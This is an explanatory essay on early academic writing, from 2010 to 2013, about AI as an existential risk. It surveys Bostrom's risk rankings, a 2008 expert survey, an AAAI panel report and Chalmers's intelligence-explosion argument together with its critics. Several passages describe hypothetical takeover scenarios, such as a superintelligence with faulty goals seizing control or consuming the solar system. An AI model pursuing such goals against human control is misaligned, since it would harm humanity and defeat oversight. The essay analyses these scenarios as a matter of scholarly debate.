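# AI as the top existential risk: the publications of 2010 to 2013

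## Where did AI stand among existential risks before 2010?

An existential risk is a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Examples include all-out nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he complained that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about the subject.

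For AI, at least, that began to change between 2010 and 2013. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, published a long paper on machines that surpass human intelligence. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a small Californian group, wrote two academic book chapters on the same subject. The founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced it at Cambridge. Bostrom restated his case for a public policy audience in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). These publications brought AI into academic discussion of human extinction. Whether they also made it the top risk depends on what "top" means and on where AI stood beforehand.

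### What makes a risk existential

In 2002 Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and how severely. A car theft harms one person, who can recover. A genocide can destroy a people but leaves the species alive. The thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone but is survivable. Existential risks are both global and, in his word, terminal. Such a disaster would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

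A very large disaster need not be existential. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, and he said a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential either. Conversely, a world government that permanently stopped technological progress would be an existential disaster even though people went on living under it.

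Bostrom's 2013 paper illustrates the difference with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the biggest gap between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the gap between 99% and 100% was much bigger, because killing the last 1% also prevents all later human history. The paper also lists four classes of existential catastrophe, in which humanity goes extinct, stagnates forever, reaches technological maturity in an irremediably bad form, or reaches it in good order and ruins itself afterwards. The classes other than extinction matter for AI in particular, because a machine in control of the world might keep people alive but deprive them of nearly everything they could have had.

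In 2002, Bostrom called the first detonation of an atomic bomb the first man-made existential risk, because some people at the time feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have done so, but nobody could be sure beforehand, and Bostrom considered that uncertainty enough to make it a risk in the sense that should guide decisions. The percentages that follow likewise express how strongly somebody believed something on the evidence available, and are not based on a record of past extinctions.

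### Three ways to come first

Someone who calls AI the top existential risk may mean that it is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. They may instead mean that AI carries the largest expected loss, which is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the amount it would destroy. Or they may mean that one more researcher or million dollars would avert more expected loss if devoted to AI than to anything else.

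These can differ completely, though they are easy to confuse. An imaginary world with three hazards, where all the figures are invented, can serve as an example.

| Hazard | Chance this century | Share of the future lost | Expected loss | Expected loss averted by the next $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plague | 4% | 50% | 2% | 0.005% |
| Machine | 3% | 100% | 3% | 0.001% |
| Comet | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

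The plague is the most likely catastrophe, but it would leave a stunted civilisation with half of its prospects, so the machine has the larger expected loss. The comet ranks far behind on both measures. The next $10 million would nevertheless be best spent on the comet, because telescopes are cheap and effective, and the money would cut the chance of an impact from 0.1% to 0.08%. The same sum would cut the chance of the plague only from 4% to 3.99%, since governments in this world already spend heavily on disease, and the chance of the machine catastrophe only from 3% to 2.999%, since nobody yet knows what to work on. If every existential catastrophe destroyed the whole future, ranking the risks by probability and by expected loss would give the same order, but ranking them by how much good extra effort would do could still give a different one.

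Bostrom made two points in 2002 that support this distinction. He wrote that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if it is probable and if our actions can change its probability. He also wrote that some of the lesser existential risks are fairly cheap to counter, for example by mapping near-Earth objects. A publication from 2010 to 2013 therefore counts as putting AI first only if its authors claim that AI has the highest probability, the largest expected loss or the best return on further effort. Listing AI first is not enough, because authors order lists for many reasons.

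### Good's argument of 1965

Much of the later writing on AI and extinction starts from a short argument by the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. Turing had already remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would probably outstrip us and take control, as Muehlhauser records in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Good supplied a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. The argument then runs:

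1. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided the machine is "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often omit the condition.

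Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny once one accepts the definition. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which requires the improvements to keep coming and to come fast. If each generation of machines manages only half the improvement of the generation before it, every machine still designs a better one, as Good says, but the total gain never reaches twice the first step. The philosopher David Thorstad makes roughly this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he argues that in most fields good ideas become harder to find as research goes on. His closest example is computer hardware capacity, which kept doubling steadily between 1971 and 2014 only because firms added more labour and money, while the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold. He does not claim that an explosion is impossible, but he argues that its defenders need strong evidence for the growth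 they assume, and Good's few lines contain none.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Barrat reads this as a hope that the machine would rescue humanity from the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, which would make AI the remedy for the other hazards on the list. Good did not present his argument as a reason to fear AI above other dangers, though he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge quoted that forecast in his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity* and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea.

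In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He wrote the note for an award ceremony, but nobody read it aloud there, and Barrat thinks that probably only the assistant knew of it. Other authors were therefore working from the hopeful view Good had expressed in 1965.

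### Bostrom's order of 2002

Bostrom, then at Yale, divides existential catastrophes in his 2002 paper into four groups with deliberately homely names. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops much further. In a shriek, some advanced civilisation arises but realises only a sliver of what would have been desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation slowly loses what we value. He ranks the bangs roughly by how probable he thinks they are:

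1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear holocaust
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered biological agent
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. something unforeseen
8. physics disasters
9. naturally occurring disease
10. asteroid or comet impact
11. runaway global warming

AI ranks fourth, behind nuclear war and ahead of engineered disease and climate change. Bostrom offers the ranking more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim, and he gives no percentage for any single risk.

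He argues the danger of nanotechnology in more detail than the danger of AI. Mature nanotechnology would allow people to build bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on organic matter. Such a robot looks easier to make than a worldwide defence against it, and its makers would need neither rare isotopes nor large, conspicuous factories. An arms race between states that had the technology might also lead to war. He gives AI one short paragraph, arguing that we might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate us, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". In his example, somebody asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, which kills the person who asked. He does not explain, at least in that paragraph, why a programmer would make such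 a mistake or why others could not correct it in time.

Fourth place probably understates AI's share of his worry. Superintelligence turns up again among the shrieks, where a flawed machine takes over and carries out its faulty goals, or where a small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on everyone else. Another shriek begins with an upload, a mind that somebody has copied from a brain into a computer, which improves itself until it dominates the world. Bostrom says the shrieks have substantial probability. But he never adds up the AI scenarios across his groups, so no one can say where AI as a whole would stand in his order. (Nanotechnology also appears twice, and both times among the bangs.)

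He does estimate the risk from all the hazards together, writing that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, but he sets no date by which the disaster would have to happen. In 1996, the philosopher John Leslie had estimated 30% over five centuries, a figure that Wikipedia repeats in an archived version of its article *Global catastrophic risk*.

Bostrom does not seem to have ranked AI low because he thought it was far away. His 1998 paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. In 2002 he recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and he counts superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He reasons that we will have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early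 would help with the other hazards, a view close to Good's opening sentence. For example, superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the time between the first dangerous nanorobots and an adequate defence. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, except possibly by helping people create uploads. The 2002 paper therefore gave readers with money to spend on the future of humanity a reason to speed AI up, alongside its warning about AI's goals.

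### The Oxford survey of 2008

Six years later Bostrom and a colleague asked other people. On 17–20 July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, his research group at Oxford, held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and participants received an informal questionnaire. It asked for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, give these medians:

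| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
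| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI and nanotechnology weapons tie for first place as causes of extinction, but AI ranks seventh of eight as a possible cause of a million deaths, below nuclear terrorism. For a billion deaths, it ties with natural pandemics. Between a billion deaths and extinction, the median for natural pandemics falls a hundredfold while the median for AI stays the same, which illustrates why a list of existential risks cannot simply be a list of large disasters. Medians can hide variation, but these suggest that many respondents saw an AI disaster as close to all or nothing.

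The tie is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom do not give the number of respondents. They left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some people left a blank to mean zero. They advise caution and mention two biases. Under unpacking bias, people tend to assign more probability to a danger once it is split into parts, and under the availability heuristic, they judge an event likelier when examples come easily to mind. The categories also overlap. The wars presumably include the nuclear wars and might be expected to include most uses of nanotechnology weapons, yet the median for all wars is lower than the median for those weapons. If one groups the hazards by technology, the separate half of one per cent for accidents would put nanotechnology ahead, though sums of medians may not mean much.

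The sample was also probably skewed. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a group to which Bostrom belonged, reported in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008) that he and Milan Cirkovic had organised the meeting to bring together authors from their new book on global catastrophic risks. They came from many disciplines, according to the University of Oxford's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference 2008* (2009). But people who write about catastrophes, or travel to a conference on them, are likely to take them more seriously than their colleagues do.

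The 5% for AI is also ambiguous because, unlike nuclear weapons, superintelligent AI did not yet exist, and the questionnaire did not ask whether it would by 2100. Two people who would want very different things from a government could therefore both answer 5%. One might be certain that superintelligent AI would arrive but think the danger slight, while the other might give it a 10% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of killing everybody if it did.

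Even so, Sandberg and Bostrom's table shows that in one small, self-selected circle AI already stood joint first by probability of extinction, with a median five times that for nuclear war and more than twice that for an engineered pandemic. Climate change was not among the listed hazards, though several respondents wrote in disasters that a changing climate would cause. The survey did not measure expected loss, and because all three of its levels of severity counted deaths, it had no category for a flawed machine that leaves people alive but permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The respondents had no common view on where effort should go. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, there was much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology, and opinions on AI and other emerging technologies ranged from withholding funds to starting crash programmes that would get them into the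 right hands.

### The panel of AI researchers

The people who built AI systems mostly saw the matter differently. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading researchers under Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell. According to its page on the panel, the association asked them to address the myths and potential realities behind public anxieties about the long-term future of AI. The panellists corresponded for some months and met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009.

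The chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They write that the panel had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and that there was "overall skepticism" about it, about a "coming singularity" and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. One of the panel's three subgroups wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were, and to turn attention to nearer and more tractable problems. The other two worked on such problems: privacy, malicious software that learns about its victims, and legal liability when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

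This judgement deserves weight because it comes from people who knew the technology well. But the chairs mention a rationale for the scientists' "overall comfort" without setting it out, so a reader cannot tell whether the panel rejected Good's step 3, thought ultraintelligent machines too distant to matter, or expected to keep control of them. The closest they come to evidence is a remark that AI scientists openly called the field's progress somewhat disappointing, which is relevant to when such machines might arrive but hardly at all to what they would do. Researchers also had a professional interest in public confidence, which is a reason to want their argument in writing, though it does not make them wrong.

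It is also unclear how far the panel and the Oxford respondents disagreed. Horvitz and Selman give no probability and do not compare AI with nuclear war or disease. An extinction risk of 5% over nine decades is low by most standards, and a panellist could have accepted that figure and still signed the report. The two groups clearly differed over how much attention such outcomes deserved. The conference treated a small chance of extinction as a subject for study, while the panel's subgroup thought the public was already dwelling on such outcomes too much.

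The panel's members still agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computational systems would be valuable. Some also wanted to define "intelligence explosion" better and classify its possible forms, which they expected would help in judging how likely and how dangerous each one was.

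## How did Chalmers argue in 2010 that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence?

Some members of the AAAI panel had wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and David Chalmers published one the year after their report. He was known for his work on consciousness, but he had been interested in the idea of an intelligence explosion since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He thought about it further after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. The resulting paper, *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), ran to nearly sixty pages in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

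Chalmers did not claim that the main ideas were new. They had circulated on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops of the Singularity Institute, while most academics ignored them, perhaps because they sounded speculative. He wanted to turn them into premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false and accept the consequences of denying it.

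### The premises and their timetable

Chalmers uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, then absent defeaters there will be AI+ soon after.
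3. If there is AI+, then absent defeaters AI++ will follow soon after that.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. These are long periods compared with earlier predictions. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades (before about 2040), but he put its probability before 2100 at over one half. He thought the main obstacle was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Steady improvement in hardware was therefore, in his view, a poor guide to dates. He gave no probabilities for the later steps when he stated the argument.

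In the phrase "absent defeaters", Chalmers uses "defeater" only for something that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. If the word covered anything that prevents superintelligence, the argument would be nearly empty. A nuclear war that wrecked the computer industry would be a defeater, but a law of nature that made it impossible to build anything cleverer than a person would instead make one of the premises false.

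### Reaching the human level

Chalmers supports premise 1 mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would behave roughly as a human does and so would count as AI. He uses "emulation" to mean a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

Philosophers had long disputed such claims. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose held that human thought goes beyond what any algorithm can do, and Hubert Dreyfus held that it does not consist of following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but adds that his argument does not require AI to be an ordinary computer. If the brain exploits some peculiar quantum process, as Penrose believed, engineers might build a device that exploits it too. John Searle and Ned Block objected instead that an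 emulation might behave correctly yet have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. A machine that produced apparently superintelligent plans and inventions would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

That leaves people who believe that something nonphysical affects what the brain does and cannot be reproduced artificially. Chalmers thinks the evidence is against them but does not consider the matter settled.

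He also argues from evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. In 2012 the journal published 26 commentaries on the paper, and Chalmers answered many of them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. In one of the commentaries, Bostrom and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute pointed out a selection effect that weakens the argument from evolution. Even if intelligent life arises on only one planet in a billion billion, everybody who wonders how hard it is for evolution to produce intelligence will live on a planet where it did, so we can learn little about the difficulty from the fact that it happened here.

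Chalmers thought there were answers to this, including that intelligence evolved separately in animals as distant from us as octopuses. But he conceded that emulation should now be the main argument for premise 1, with evolution secondary. Another commentator, Arkady Plotnitsky, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate before long. Chalmers replied with what he called a seat-of-the-pants estimate: good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, a second century for any remaining structure in the brain, and a third for a body and surroundings. This timescale makes premise 1 easier to accept, but someone could accept it and still expect no AI in the lifetime of anyone now living.

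### Getting past the human level

Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it is easy to improve in ways that yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible because, as he observes, better sex does not produce more intelligent children. But programs can nearly always be improved. If people produced AI through machine learning, they could probably improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer soon afterwards, and something similar applies to artificial evolution.

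Brain emulation is the method that best supports premise 1, but it does little to support premise 2, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Chalmers accepts this and argues that emulation would still help people find an extendible method. Researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, and learn from them how thinking works. This is plausible, but if AI arrives through emulation, premise 2 becomes a prediction that this research will succeed.

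An opponent could also say that human beings are as intelligent as anything can be, or that we can create intelligence up to our own level but no higher. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible, and it would be an odd coincidence if either limit fell exactly at the human level.

### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 restates Good's argument and adds its missing assumption. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some factor. If it can create an AI that surpasses it by at least the same factor, and each later AI can do the same, the series will eventually reach AI++. To support this step, Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

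An example with invented numbers shows how much the outcome depends on whether the gains shrink. Human designers have an intelligence of 1, and AI++ begins at 100, a multiple that Chalmers also uses as an illustration. In both columns, the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers. In the middle column, every later machine also improves on its predecessor by 10%. In the right-hand column, the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns.

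| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth is more than 100 times as intelligent as the human designers, but if the gain halves with each generation, the machines never get more than about 21% above those designers.

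Even if intelligence had no ceiling, that would not be enough, because growth could still be very slow. If the first gain is 10%, the second is 10% divided by two, the third is 10% divided by three, and so on, intelligence grows without limit but takes about 60 billion billion generations to reach 100.

If each generation takes two years to design the next, 49 generations take 98 years, which stretches the meaning of "within decades". The timetable therefore also depends on Chalmers's assumption that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the human brain. He also describes a case where every new machine is twice as fast as its predecessor as well as 10% more intelligent. The first generation then needs two years, the next one year and the one after that six months, so any number of generations fits into four years. He grants that the laws of physics would stop this process before anything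 became infinite, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are near the physical limits of speed or intelligence.

The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine that people can build, and for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. The machines also don't have to improve by small steps. Chalmers thinks that designers could "hill-leap", meaning that they could identify a promising kind of mind quite different from the current design and build it directly. This would help them avoid getting stuck with a design that no small change improves.

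Chalmers offers little direct evidence for the thesis. He suggests that a 10% gain in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a further gain well above 10%. He also argues that the relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

Chalmers also restates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. This version starts with any ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where a better programmer can write a program that programs better still. If that ability explodes, every other ability that rises with it will explode too. This version is useful because people who worry about superintelligence care whether a machine could do science, make weapons or take over the world,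 not how it scores on tests. Each of these abilities might or might not rise with programming skill. Chalmers regards the strength of these connections as an open question, but he suspects that enough of them hold to make an explosion interesting. He finds the claim more plausible for science than for happiness.

### What could stop the process

Chalmers divides the obstacles to the intelligence explosion into three groups. Structural obstacles would prevent the series of machines from starting or make it peter out, as in the right-hand column of the table. Correlation obstacles would leave us with machines that excel at designing machines but are unimpressive at everything else. Defeaters prevent people or machines from using abilities they have.

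Some defeaters are circumstances, such as disasters and shortages. A global war or an accident with self-copying nanotechnology might end technological progress before anyone builds AI, and artificial systems might cause a disaster before AI++ is developed. Shortages of energy or money could also halt the process, as they do most feedback loops in nature, though Chalmers expects the foreseeable energy supply to last for many generations of AI+.

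The other defeaters concern motives. People might lose the wish to build AI as it came closer, or governments might forbid it. An AI+ might decline to create a successor because its designers made it that way, or because it was intelligent enough to see that a successor would not be in its interests. Chalmers thinks defeaters of this kind are the most likely, but he considers it far from obvious that there will be any. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government might prevent the creation of AI, the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

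Chalmers argues that a single AI+ with a strong desire to build better machines would be enough to overcome any reluctance elsewhere only if it came first. Otherwise, other AI+ systems might already be in a position to control it.

### Replies from the symposium

By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 commentaries wholeheartedly endorsed the idea of an intelligence explosion, and about eleven were sympathetic to it. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven were thoroughly sceptical, but only three of those seven discussed his premises in detail.

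Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher in Canberra and Zurich whom Chalmers counted as a supporter, agreed with essentially all of the 2010 paper but thought it left unclear what it would mean for intelligence to explode. His reply, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012), uses a formal measure that scores every agent between zero and one for its expected performance across all the environments it might face, with more weight on the simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but intelligence has an upper limit on this measure, which at face value rules out an explosion.

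Hutter illustrates the limit with games. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and after that, extra speed doesn't make them better. Perfect chess also exists in theory, though nobody can compute it. If a perfect chess player scores 1, the progress of programs that score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 looks like a slow approach to a ceiling. But if each program's score is instead 1 divided by its distance from perfection, the same three programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and their progress looks like an explosion. Hutter finds the original scale more sensible for chess but is unsure about the real world, which is far richer. He doubts that humans are already close to the upper limit but cannot rule it out.

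Chalmers recognized part of this problem in 2010. He noted that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another. He therefore allowed only measures that fit our ordinary idea of intelligence well enough. This is reasonable, but it makes the proportionality thesis hard to test, because people who agree on what a machine can do may still disagree on whether it is 10% more intelligent than the last one.

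Hutter also argued that faster thinking is not the same as better thinking, and that an intelligence explosion seems implausible if computing power stays fixed, even if algorithms improve. In his reply, Chalmers agreed that speed and intelligence are hard to separate, but he thought that speed alone might be enough for most of his argument. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. He thought such a being would be many levels beyond us, whatever we call it.

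According to Chalmers, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to the induction in premise 3 on the grounds that a series of ever smaller improvements may approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because a machine counts as the next one only if it improves on its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. But if improvements shrink, the next machine in his sense never arrives, so the argument still needs a reason to expect it. Chalmers saw this, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the argument's success might depend largely on it.

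Chalmers reports a more relevant comparison from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. The teacher suggested that a superteacher, better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, who could train better ones again, until there was a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better than another probably does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain eventually sets a limit. Chalmers thinks a defender of the original argument can reply that machine design is different. But the defender then has to show that it differs in the relevant way, and Good's reasoning alone does not show this, because it applies equally well to teachers.

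The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that if superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they have probably arisen already and created many simulated people, and we are probably among them. He expected these creators to destroy us before we reached AI++ and could threaten them. Chalmers replied that the creators would probably run most of their simulations unobserved and look only at the statistics at the end, so they would have little to fear from us. Prinz also thought we might destroy ourselves in more ordinary ways, through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and said he was content with a conclusion that holds absent defeaters. That conclusion would still be true if a nuclear war or a pandemic happened first, so the argument does not show whether superintelligence is more likely than either.

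### Thorstad on the proportionality thesis

Thorstad later gave the proportionality thesis the scrutiny that Chalmers had found lacking in 2012. He objects that the comparison with Turing is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. A sceptic can grant that progress was more than proportionate then and still doubt that it will remain so over many generations of machines. The example also confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design one. It is also not obvious that his machines could design anything at all, the ability they would have needed to pass on. These criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis with hardly any direct evidence from the 2010 paper.

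Thorstad also gives reasons to expect the opposite. One is that good ideas become harder to find, which he compares to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but in the 2000s to less than one. Thorstad argues that this decline comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so machines doing the research would run into it too.

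He also expects bottlenecks. Suppose that a research cycle takes ten months, with nine spent on thinking and programming and one on waiting for a factory to make new chips. A machine that did the thinking and programming instantly would still need a month for each cycle, so the process could never go more than ten times faster. With that limit, the 49 generations in the earlier example would take about thirteen years instead of less than four. That would be a serious problem for writers who expect an explosion within days or months, but Chalmers's premise allows decades. To threaten it, a bottleneck would have to be much tighter, or the gains would have to shrink.

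Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, which found that performance improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

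Hutter's problem with scales affects part of this evidence. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program's rating rises in a straight line, those odds rise exponentially. A straight line on a graph is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion until somebody justifies the scale, though Thorstad may still be right about intelligence.

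Thorstad also calls the explosion an extraordinary claim and thinks its falsity should be uncontroversial. He has in mind faster growth than Chalmers defended. If AI++ means a hundredfold increase and "within decades" means fifty years, Chalmers's premise 3 requires average growth of just under 10% a year. That is a lot to sustain for half a century, but it is much slower than the growth in a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad discusses, in which intelligence approaches infinity after eighteen months.

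AI researchers have not, on the whole, found even a fast intelligence explosion so implausible. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents considered an argument that AI systems which do nearly all research and development would speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at 41–60%, as in two other surveys since 2016. Answers to related questions were more cautious, and the median respondent did not, overall, expect such an acceleration. Opinions are not evidence about growth rates, and the respondents may have had no better data than Chalmers. But they were much less dismissive than the AAAI panel in 2009, and it is hard to call an idea extraordinary when many people in the field give it about an even chance.

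### Whether research can outrun its own difficulty

Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, and a co-author have written a paper replying to critics of the intelligence explosion hypothesis. The co-author announced the paper in *rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions for rapid growth.

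Diminishing returns to research do not by themselves determine whether AI progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose each doubling of AI's capability takes one and a half times as much research as the last, but also doubles the amount of research the machines do in a year. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and if the first takes two years, any number of them will fit into eight years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the second takes three years and the third four and a half, so progress slows down.

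Thorstad's example from the semiconductor industry is consistent with this, since firms kept improving chips by paying for more and more researchers. Machines that could do research would supply the extra labour. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion already allow for declining research productivity, so he and their defenders disagree mainly about how quickly productivity would decline compared with the growth of the artificial workforce.

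One can express the comparison as the number of times capability doubles each time total research doubles. If the artificial workforce grows in step with capability, progress speeds up when this number is above one and slows down when it is below one. The number is about 1.7 in the first case above and 0.6 in the second. After a reader found an error in one of the paper's estimates, the co-author agreed that the 90% interval should run from 0.82 to 2.42. This interval includes values that would produce an explosion and values that would not.

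The same reader questioned whether extra computing power would enlarge the workforce in this way, because copies of an AI system are identical and lack the varied training and ideas of human researchers. Five copies of a chatbot would not come up with ideas five times as good. The co-author replied in the discussion of *rebooting the singularity* that the copies would work on different tasks in parallel, and imagined a talented researcher called Ava whom a laboratory could duplicate at will. The duplicates could retrain and develop their own ideas, while a laboratory that kept hiring ordinary people would have to accept less and less able ones. The reader agreed that a few Avas would be useful but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of her blind spots, and that science advances largely through disagreement between people who think differently.

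## Did Chalmers treat AI as the greatest danger?

Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion would be "one of the most important events in the history of the planet". He listed possible benefits, including a cure for every known disease and an end to poverty, and possible dangers, including the end of the human race, an arms race between warring machines, and the power to destroy the planet. He concluded that even a small chance of such an event was reason to think about the forms it might take and whether people could influence the outcome.

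Chalmers did not rank AI against other dangers. In the 2010 paper, he mentioned war (including nuclear war) and nanotechnology accidents only as events that might prevent an intelligence explosion, or as disasters that AI might itself cause. He mentioned disease only as something superintelligence might cure, and he did not mention climate change. He gave no probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, and he did not claim that it was the most likely cause of one or that it carried the largest expected loss. He explicitly declined to settle whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad. He also did not compare the value of thinking about AI with the value of working on anything else.

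The paper doesn't give enough information to rank AI against other dangers, because Chalmers never estimated how likely a superintelligence would be to have the wrong values. He discussed at some length what that probability depends on. He also gave a probability for human-level AI by 2100, and wrote that if a powerful AI with the wrong values ever existed, we could expect a disaster by our own standards. If, for example, the chance of superintelligence this century were 50% and the chance of it having the wrong values were 10%, the chance of disaster would be 5%, the same as the Oxford survey's median for extinction by AI. If the chance of wrong values were 1%, the chance of disaster would be 0.5%, half that survey's median for nuclear war.

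### Good for whom

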